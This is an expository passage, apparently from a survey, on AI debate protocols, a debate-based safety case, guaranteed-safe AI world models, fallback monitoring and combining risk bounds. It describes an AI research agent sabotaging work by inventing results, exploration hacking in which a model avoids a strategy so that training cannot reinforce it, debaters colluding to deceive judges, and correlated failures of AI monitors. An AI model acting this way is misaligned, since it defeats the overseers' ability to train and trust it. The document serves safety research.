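The original analysis gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so it didn't show that a real system could play the honest side. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that the honest side can win with limited computation, even against an opponent with no such limit. For a task with T steps and a memory of size S (here, the running total), the requirements grow as follows:

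- The honest debater's computation grows like T log T, which is only slightly more than doing the task.
- The judge's computation grows like S log T.
- The number of human judgements is fixed, however long the task.

A second version lets the judge cross-examine a debater by questioning separate copies of it that haven't seen the earlier messages. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that part, so the judge's work no longer depends on the size of the memory. The result also covers open-ended requests, where Alice first proposes a plan and then has to justify it step by step.

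The theorem assumes that a person with enough time could check the whole task from a written record, and that the debaters can produce this record and accurately predict human judgements. In the example, Alice and Bob each predict a million judgements and a person makes one. The theorem also assumes that the human judgement is right.

Another theorem covers judgements that vary from person to person. The paper's example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice might exclude a study and estimate that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

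This version works well only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to changes in the judgements. If the probability of every judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K points. The number of human judgements grows in proportion to K². A plan that fails if any of its 1,000 steps is unsound has a K of around 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one error. K² is then a million, so checking every step would take fewer judgements.

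Even for K = 1, the paper's constants require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, so reaching 95% takes a majority vote over about 65 debates. The researchers checked a version of this theorem with different constants in Lean. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that use only one AI system for similar tasks, so debate may not be the only way to get such a guarantee.

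### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a record that people can check may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Recursive debate avoids writing out the whole record by following only one branch of the argument. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into a few subclaims, and the other, Bob, picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

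In a 2020 post, Beth Barnes described a problem from tests with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of the post, calls this the "obfuscated argument" problem and says the researchers had no fix for it.

For example, suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. She splits the claim into subclaims: it has no factor from 2 to 1,000, none from 1,001 to 2,000, and so on. Bob can use the fast Miller–Rabin test to find out that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The factors of 8,051 (83 and 97) are easy to find, but no known method can factor a product of two large, randomly chosen primes in a reasonable time. If Alice claims that such a product is prime, both debaters know that a subclaim is false, but neither knows which.

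Bob can only guess which subclaim is false. If one in ten is false at each of five levels, his guesses lead to the flaw in one debate out of 100,000. Alice wins nearly all the others, so training would reward her for arguing this way.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob can express doubt without locating the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits claims into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

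1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their errors might be linked. Alice gains if these new probabilities show that she was right about the old one, and loses if they show the opposite.
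4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 are repeated for it.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false, so the main claim fails. Alice can pick a subclaim and say that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

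But Bob could make the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. Alice would then gain 0.1 every time, a small penalty for Bob after getting a true conclusion rejected. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the previous one, so its guarantee for honest provers covers only arguments that can withstand small errors.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, however the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. If the conclusion is that most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do, then reversing the conclusion requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

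The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake, and the revision of July 2026 contains the corrected result. It has two parts, for a debate with *d* levels:

- If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does.
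- For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times her share of correct answers, plus a small margin. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

Alice therefore loses reward by giving wrong answers to a good Bob. A second theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to her best strategy knowing that Bob will respond with his best strategy. If both play close enough to this equilibrium, Alice answers a fraction of more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

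With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 1%, more than 95% of the answers are guaranteed to be correct, but the conditions are strict. Honest play earns at least 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, and each side's average reward must be within 0.0000024 (1% of this amount) of the best it could get. For all but about two questions in a million, Alice must also have a stable argument with subclaims she can answer. With ten subclaims at each level, the formula for Bob's computation gives an upper limit of about 4.5 × 10²² for each bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. A trained Bob might need much less.

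The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run that procedure. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. True claims can also lose if Alice has only unstable arguments for them, such as a long mathematical proof in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

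### The safety case based on debate

A safety case is a developer's argument and evidence that a system can be used safely for a particular purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by inventing results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

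The case rests on four claims. The table breaks them down and lists the evidence for each part, including the later theorem on prover-estimator debate.

| Claim | What has to be true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent has become good at the game | Near-optimal strategies exist that need limited computation | Proved for the idealised game |
| | Training has stopped improving the agent | Measurable |
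| | It stopped near the best possible play | Assumed |
| 2. Good play means mostly correct answers | Debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate of every argument | Proved if the conditions on Alice's arguments hold |
| | An exhaustive debate reaches the truth | Assumed, and measurable only where people know the answers |
| | Small errors don't change its result | Assumed |
| 3. The agent stays honest in use | Training continues on everything the agent does | Measurable |
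| | This keeps the error rate low | Assumed, since it depends on claims 1 and 2 |
| 4. The setting tolerates some errors | Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Assumed, on the basis of expert analysis |
| | Z bad actions in one run are unlikely | Calculated from the error rate |

An exhaustive debate could fail to reach the truth for several reasons. Experienced researchers often know that an approach will work but cannot give a step-by-step argument for it. Alice might also use a word in two senses, so that "close" means one metre in one subclaim and two metres in another. Prover-estimator debate follows only one branch and has no cross-examination to expose the inconsistency. The judge during training is a model that simulates people, so it can add its own errors to theirs.

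Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases of this kind for focusing too little on how developers would reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

### What finite training leaves open

Buhl and colleagues call their argument an "asymptotic guarantee" because it infers good behaviour from high performance in training. The theorems describe play at or near the optimum, and none bounds the number of training steps needed to get there. The sketch cites the fact that computers can solve small games of this type quickly if they can list every strategy in a table, but nobody can list the strategies of a large neural network.

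In principle, developers could tell from Alice's average reward whether training has succeeded, but the average would be hard to measure precisely enough. If rewards typically varied by 0.1 between debates, it would take about 1.7 billion debates to measure the average to within 0.0000024. Also, a high reward is reassuring only if Bob is playing well.

Bob may play badly because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose Bob could expose invented data but has only a one-in-a-billion chance of trying this in any given debate. Over a million debates, he has a 99.9% chance of never trying it. Alice's false answers then keep winning, and the training curves level off as they would at the optimum.

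The safety case therefore requires "exploration guarantees", evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain them. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and train Bob further to beat her. If her reward hardly falls, there was probably little left for Bob to discover. But the test would give the same result if Bob went on avoiding the winning argument. Other ideas, including heuristic arguments like those of the Alignment Research Center, use the network's internal structure.

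Even successful training leaves some errors. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are errors, and sabotage requires 30 errors. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 in one run is about one in five million. But an agent that makes 30 errors in every third run and none in the others has the same average error rate, and it could sabotage a third of its runs. A limit on the average therefore isn't enough for claim 4 unless something also prevents errors from clustering. Buhl and colleagues mention the related danger that separate runs might coordinate despite the resets.

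The argument fails for tasks where a single error is unacceptable. If a robot kills someone, later training can't undo it. Buhl and colleagues restrict their case to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions do little damage before the next round of training. For other settings, they suggest generating many possible actions and using debate to choose among them before the system acts, but they don't claim this would be sufficient.

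### Debate experiments in 2025 and 2026

The main recent experiments test whether debate helps a judge, not whether the theorems' conditions hold. They use a few rounds of ordinary argument, without the recursive splitting or the probability estimates, and they don't measure stability.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, come closest, because they trained the debaters. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The model solved problems in the role of Alice and criticised the solutions in the role of Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

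Without Bob, Alice learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. In another test, training improved the model's accuracy even when prompts told it to misbehave. This is mildly encouraging about exploration, but following such a prompt is different from deliberately hiding a strategy from training.

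These results required limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. With such a judge, the best strategy isn't honest, and better training makes the problem worse. Kenton and colleagues report that a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues also found that accuracy rose and that the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

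Kenton and colleagues trained one model in both roles at the same time, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that Alice always faces a strong response. The Kenton experiment therefore doesn't show whether training can reach the equilibrium in the Brown-Cohen theorem.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which one model defends its answer unopposed. The experiments used five pairs of debater and judge on programming and logic puzzles, without training the models. On a score that weights right and wrong answers equally, debate improved the judges' verdicts by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and had no measurable effect for the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked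 the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Rounds after the first critique made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues say they don't test the full safety case.

Most of these judges were AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also recruited 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person judged a dispute about a little-known scientific or technological development, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy had no significant effect. With two options, guessing would have given 50%. Giving several people weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

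Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. In groups of similar AI judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority corrected theirs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that consultancy helped AI judges more than debate did when the consultant was right, but made them much less accurate when the consultant was wrong.

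*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges did better in debates as their general ability increased. It warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, though the simple form of debate assumes they won't. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. It reports that this improved judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9%, but the method gives up the competition that the debate theorems depend on.

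## From the world model to the world

The certificate for the delivery robot puts the collision risk at no more than 0.0012 per trip. Suppose people in the building are harder to avoid than the engineers assumed, so that a collision from Near has a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01. The real risk is then about 0.0022, which exceeds the limit of 0.002. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a collision probability of 0.01, which is wrong for this building.

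### What a wrong model does to each guarantee

Some proofs still hold despite this error. The proof that the robot can't go from Clear to a collision without passing through Near depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. It fails if the model leaves out a move. Suppose people sometimes step out of a doorway straight into the robot's path, so that one step in a thousand from Clear ends in a collision. The proof then no longer holds in the building, and the risk per trip is again 0.0022, even if the collision probability from Near is 0.01 after all.

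More computation can't correct either error, because further cycles of interval iteration only compute the wrong number more precisely. Simulated trips have the same problem, since 2,495 of them without a collision give 95% confidence only about the simulated robot. Real trips avoid it because they sample the building's true probabilities, but the resulting bound is valid only if the building doesn't change. In a debate between AI systems, human judgement takes the place of the world model. If the person who watches the disputed video clip misjudges distances, the honest side can lose.

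The effect of an error in the model depends on how long the system runs. For the delivery robot, the risk roughly doubles when the collision probability doubles. The robot waiting in the doorway is far more sensitive to small errors. At each step it has one chance in ten million of colliding and one in ten million of leaving safely, so its risk is 0.5. If the chance of colliding is actually three in ten million, the risk is 0.75. An error of 0.0000002 in the collision probability shifts the result by 25 percentage points because the robot waits for millions of steps.

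### The correction for n steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If every earlier step has gone as the model allows, the next one does too with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof applies as long as every step goes as the model allows, which for n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 0.90 for 1,000 steps and about 0.37 for 10,000.

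A model that lists possible moves is wrong if something happens that isn't on the list. For a model with exact probabilities, ε can be the largest difference between the modelled and true probability of any event at the next step. In the example with the wrong collision probability, ε is 0.01 whenever the robot is in Near.

The formula is pessimistic in that it counts every departure from the model as a failure, though most departures harm nobody. It is also valid only if ε bounds the error probability at each step given that the model has been right at every earlier step. If engineers know only that each step has an overall error probability of 0.0001, the safe lower bound is 1 − nε, which is still 0.90 for 1,000 steps but zero for 10,000.

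The formula gives far too low a probability when a mistake is present from the start. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers entered the wrong braking strength. The model then has a 90% chance of being right, however long the robot runs. But ε has to be 0.1 to cover the first step, so over 1,000 steps the formula gives 0.9 to the power of 1,000, which is practically zero.

ε doesn't hold against an attacker, who can deliberately cause events that may almost never happen in ordinary use. For example, in 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can change bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. A proof that a program never writes to some address doesn't rule out such a change there, because the model of the machine assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that hackers have broken into formally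 verified systems through physical weaknesses of this kind.

### Where ε could come from

Suppose the robot's controller makes ten decisions a second on a five-minute trip, or 3,000 decisions. For the model to hold throughout the trip with a probability of 0.999, ε must be no more than about one in three million. Engineers could record real trips and check every step against the model. By the rule of three, they would need nine million steps, or 250 hours of driving, without a mismatch to have 95% confidence in that bound.

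The 250 hours amount to 3,000 trips, more than the 2,495 that would certify the robot directly. Counting steps instead of trips doesn't help much, because steps a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. So even with the model, engineers are still limited by how much they can test. The model's advantage is that, once tested, it can be reused for the next controller, provided that the new controller doesn't take the robot into situations missing from the recordings.

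*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a robot's real success rate exceeds some threshold, given its success rate in simulation. This requires past data on how simulated results relate to real ones. To apply the method to a collision rate limit of 0.002, engineers would need several earlier robots with known collision rates, and each of those rates would take thousands of trips to measure.

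### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

Robotics researchers regularly run the same controller in simulation and on a real robot, and count how often it completes a task such as putting an object in a bin. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every controller did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. *SO-101 Bench* also paired simulated trials with real ones, and the two outcomes agreed in 56% to 91% of pairs, depending on the controller. The robot succeeded only in simulation in 57 pairs and only in reality in 10.

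A controller called GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones. The researchers attribute the poor real results on bin tasks largely to the plastic bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to push away. One wrong number in the world model had a large effect, as with the delivery robot.

Simulated success rates can be higher or lower than real ones, so engineers can't correct them by subtracting a fixed margin. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used a simulator learned from data, which gave slightly higher scores than real trials did. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real success. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a controller named π0 stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones. *SO-101 Bench* recommends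 treating simulated success rates as upper bounds on real ones, but the *DREAM* and *SimFoundry* results show that this isn't a general rule.

Simulators are better at ranking controllers. In *DREAM* and on two tasks in *SimFoundry*, the simulation never ranked a worse controller above a better one. But this depends on the simulator and the task. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports a correlation with reality of only 0.24 for a standard simulator on a rope-guiding task, compared with 0.83 for a stripped-down version of the researchers' own simulator. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 for general tasks but 0.74 once the researchers included three tasks that require precision.

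However, a ranking doesn't show whether a robot meets a limit. Two controllers with the same success rate may also differ in robustness, and some of their failures may be much more serious than others, as the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out.

These experiments measure completed tasks, not collisions, so they don't give a value for ε. But an error of ten percentage points on a common event gives little reason to trust the same kind of simulator on a one-in-a-thousand event.

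### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies the levels to the delivery robot.

| Level | World model | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are hidden in the training data | A controller trained on recordings of corridors |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera image |
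| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models made by humans | Many candidate models of how people walk, including the one in the textbook |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | The four states, after experts have checked every move and number |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | Braking distances derived from mechanics |
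| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "The controller never requests more than one metre per second" |

A learned simulator can make wrong predictions with high confidence in a new situation, and nobody can inspect its assumptions. Even when a model's assumptions can be audited, they may be false. An expert could find the figure of 0.01 plausible even if it were wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues would put models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, which seems generous because most of these models have no proof connecting them to physics.

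Level 4 is the most ambitious. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physical theories are completely accurate under the conditions in which AI systems operate. The specification would then also have to ensure that nobody moves the system outside those conditions. But physical laws alone don't determine where people are standing, or whether a molecule is poisonous, which depends on the cells it affects. Someone has to measure these facts or infer them from data.

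Engineers can mix levels in one system. They might use mechanics for the robot's brakes and something much weaker for the people around it.

### Sound abstraction and the price of caution

A model can leave out almost everything about a building and still support a valid proof, as long as it never rules out something that can happen. The formal version has two sets of states. X contains the real states, and f gives the probabilities of the next real state. A contains the model's states, and g gives the next one in the model. A relation *a* links each real state to the model states that describe it. The model is a sound abstraction if

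f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

where each side runs from left to right. On the left, the real system takes a step and someone then looks up the matching model state. On the right, they look up the model state first and the model takes the step. Everything that can come out on the left must also be possible on the right.

The four-state model fails this test if someone can step out of a doorway and into the robot, because the real system can then go directly from Clear to a collision. Engineers can either add the missing move to the model or redefine Clear to apply only when the robot is out of reach of any door, which makes Near more common.

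Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, defends this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model needs to be accurate but not exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the temperature. Similarly, if the probability of a collision is 0.013, "between 0.005 and 0.02" is correct, while "0.01" is more exact but false.

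A more cautious model gives weaker bounds. The range from 0.005 to 0.02 is already enough for the delivery robot to fail its limit. If the model allows any collision probability from 0 to 1, the risk per trip can be as high as 0.1, and if the chance of meeting someone is unknown too, the only valid bound is 1.

Human behaviour raises the same difficulty, because the specification has to hold for everything the model lets people do. If the model lets people do anything, no proof can rule out contact, because someone can run into a parked robot. Engineers can still prove that the robot will be stationary when contact occurs if they assume a limit on how fast people move. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared takes 2 seconds and 1 metre to stop. If people move at up to 1.5 metres per second, someone walking towards the robot can cover 3 metres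 in that time, so it must start braking when anyone is within 4 metres. Reducing the robot's speed to 0.2 metres per second shortens this distance to 0.64 metres, but every trip takes five times as long.

It is hard to find a limit on how people behave in conversations that is comparable to a speed limit. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound abstraction of human psychology. If users in the model can do anything with a chatbot's answer, the verifier would reject almost every answer, because almost any answer could lead to harm. Someone would have to justify any restriction on what those users do.

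### Monitoring with a fallback controller

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system in use for signs that the model is inaccurate. Switching off the system isn't always safe, since a moving car needs a controller, so they propose a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their example of a self-driving car, the backup has a shorter specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. For the delivery robot, the main controller might rely on a detailed model of how people walk, while the backup only has to stop the robot and assumes only that the brakes work.

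The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. A robot approaching a wall at 1 metre per second, with the brakes described above, needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to notice a problem and react, it must start doing so while the robot is at least 1.3 metres from the wall. If braking begins only 0.9 metres away, the quantity v² − d from the barrier certificate starts at 0.1 and stays there, so the robot hits the wall at 0.32 metres per second.

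The backup's model can also be wrong. If a wet floor halves the braking force, a robot that starts braking 1 metre from the wall hits it at 0.71 metres per second, even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed.

Monitoring works best when the model's errors show up before they cause harm, as longer braking distances do. If the collision probability has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, a monitor that places imaginary bets needs more than 15 collisions on average before it raises the alarm, even if it bets the best stake. If the model omits a possible move, such as the step out of the doorway, the first sign of the error may be the accident itself. If a chatbot's advice injures someone weeks later, no backup controller can take over.

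Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless it passes verification again. With ε = 0.0001, a limit of 1,000 steps keeps the probability that the model holds at about 0.90. Ten periods in a row reduce it to 0.37, unless the engineers use what they observed in each period to correct the model.

A guarantee that depends on a model gives engineers a precise list of conditions to monitor. Another commenter on Ammann's post, a sceptic, thought monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" for anyone who really had a guarantee, which would be right if the guarantee were unconditional. The complaint does apply to the name "guaranteed safe AI", which suggests an unconditional guarantee. A researcher who works on the programme called the name a misnomer in the same discussion.

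### Why "collision" is easier to specify than "harmful advice"

Engineers can define a collision as contact between the robot and a person above a stated force. Sensors can measure this, and the definition leaves few doubtful cases, but it omits other kinds of harm. For instance, a robot that parks in front of a fire exit satisfies a rule against collisions, so somebody has to add a rule about exits.

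Nobody has a comparable definition for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider two definitions of "harmful". If it means that the advice leads to harm, the world model needs detailed facts about the user and the world. For example, advice to skip meals for a day is harmless to most people but dangerous to some with diabetes. If it means that the chatbot *believes* the advice to be harmful, the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. Under either definition, reasonable people disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm.

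Developers can replace a safety property that is hard to measure with a substitute that is easier to measure, such as a ban on naming any of a thousand dangerous substances. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. A model trained to satisfy the ban might learn to describe a substance without naming it. The proof that it never uses the forbidden names would still be valid, but it would not show that the model is safe.

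Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7. A limit on collisions is at level 3, which covers handwritten rules for narrow properties. A rule in ordinary English that a black-box AI system interprets is at level 2, and most rules about harmful advice are of this kind. Level 7 would cover everything people want in every context.

Specifying the whole system instead of its parts can help. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a person, so the neural network that processes a robot's camera images has no complete formal specification. The robot as a whole can still have one that forbids collisions. This doesn't help with a chatbot, because the harm takes place in the user's life, outside any system the developers control.

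A programming language can't close this gap either. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) argues that for most software, whether a specification serves its purpose depends on the outside world and isn't purely technical. The same problem arises when a Lean proof proves the wrong statement, but it is harder here because there is no written original to compare with the specification.

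Sometimes people can replace an undefinable property with a definable one. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal for DNA synthesis machines that prove their products safe for humans, which he thinks would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied under Ammann's post that he had meant something simpler, in which a safety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else. That is easy to specify, though the board can still make mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues include among their examples one that requires the harder version, an AI system that can verify whether the risk from a given sequence is below a set bound. Hatfield-Dodds's objection fully applies to that system.

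### The dispute over feasibility

Ammann names Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson as the programme's two most substantial critics. Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved properties of the computer's design, not of the landing. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

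Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a model makes them explicit. This is a good answer to the charge that models can be wrong, but it doesn't show that building one is worth the effort. A better reason to build one is that a verifier can compute what the assumptions imply. For the delivery robot, the verifier shows that the limit of 0.002 holds for any collision probability up to 0.018, a figure that a list of threats wouldn't provide. Engineers then know which number to measure and how precisely.

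They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the AI system's model could be encoded in its weights in a form nobody can audit. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every possible plan.

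Dickson's other objections concern scale. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating human bodies in detail, and the data for this don't exist. In 2024 researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Sound abstraction answers this objection only where a coarse model is enough. A robot that drives slowly can be safe around people without any model of their brains, but nobody knows of a similar shortcut for viruses.

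When Martinez Sune pointed out that the programme doesn't require a failure rate of zero, Dickson answered that a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be far too high, and that attackers will look for the exceptions. He is right that a very low bound requires a very good model, because the bound is useless if the model is more likely to be wrong than the system is to fail. He also suspects that a model good enough for 50% confidence would be almost as hard to build as one good enough for near certainty. That isn't true of the delivery robot, where a model with no information about the collision probability already gives a bound of 0.1.

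The history of bridges partly supports the programme. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theoretical understanding has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with imperfect models and safety margins, but they wanted their bridges to stand. An AI system that searches for designs that pass every rule and still fail would be a much harder test of the rules.

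The table shows which of the objections also apply to testing.

| Objection | Proofs | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| The world model may be wrong | Yes | Yes in simulation. Real trials need no model but assume that conditions stay the same |
| The specification may be wrong | Yes | Yes, but people can judge individual cases without a general definition |
| Data about the starting conditions are missing | Yes | No, because a real trial starts from the real conditions |
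| Large networks have too many weights to analyse | Yes, for proofs about the network itself | No |
| Attackers look for exceptions | Only for exceptions outside the model | Yes, for any exception that the tests missed |
| The deployed machine may differ from the one examined | Yes | Yes |

Hatfield-Dodds's point about weights doesn't apply to every proof. Omohundro suggests a gatekeeper that checks each action an AI system proposes, together with a proof that the action is safe, so that nobody has to analyse the network. This avoids the problem of the network's size but still needs a world model and a specification.

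The sceptic who called monitoring pointless also called the whole programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair less than a year after the framework appeared. Results since then support both sides. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries are larger than most people would have expected, but they concern programs, which can be described exactly. The certificate for the tilt-rotor aircraft concerns a model, and the proof doesn't cover how a real aircraft differs from that model.

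## Combining guarantees into one figure for a decision

Whoever decides whether the delivery robot may enter a building needs a single answer. The engineers have several partial answers, such as a certificate for collisions, test results for the camera and a proof about the software that stops the motors. Each covers a different failure and has its own assumptions.

### Adding risks and multiplying them

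The union bound is the safest way to combine risks. The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

Suppose the risk per trip is at most 0.0012 for a collision, 0.0003 for a fall down the stairs and 0.0002 for a breakdown in front of a fire exit. The risk that a trip goes wrong in any of these ways is then at most 0.0017, however the failures are related. If two of them sometimes happen on the same trip, the sum counts that trip twice and is slightly too high. The bound can become useless when there are many components, since the risks of a thousand components at 0.001 each add up to 1.

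The sum also covers only the listed failures, and parts that work separately can fail together. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a Mars probe that NASA lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Engineers multiply failure probabilities when harm requires several safeguards to fail at once. Suppose three AI monitors check an agent's actions and each misses 1% of the harmful ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same harmful action only once in a million. Without assuming independence, the engineers know only that the joint rate is at most 1%. Suppose one harmful action in 200 is of a kind absent from all the monitors' training data, and all three miss it. The joint rate is then at least 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the rate calculated under independence.

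Software engineers have known about this problem since at least 1986, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that students had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Language models have a similar weakness. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

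Engineers can avoid assuming that the monitors fail independently by testing them together as one system. But to show with 95% confidence that the system misses at most one in a million harmful actions, they would need to test it on about three million harmful actions without a miss.

### Why a confidence level isn't a risk

If a test result is "at most 0.002, with 95% confidence", the remaining 5% is the share of bad robots that would pass the test. It is not the probability that a robot which has passed is bad, so adding it to the 0.002 to get a risk of 0.052 is a mistake.

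Suppose engineers test 1,000 robot designs. In 900 of them the risk is just above the limit, and 5% of these, or 45, pass by luck. The other 100 are well below the limit, and 90 pass. A third of the approved designs are therefore over the limit. If only ten of the 1,000 designs had been over the limit, the share would be about one in 1,800 with the same test. Engineers therefore need to estimate how common such designs were before testing to calculate the probability that an approved design is over the limit.

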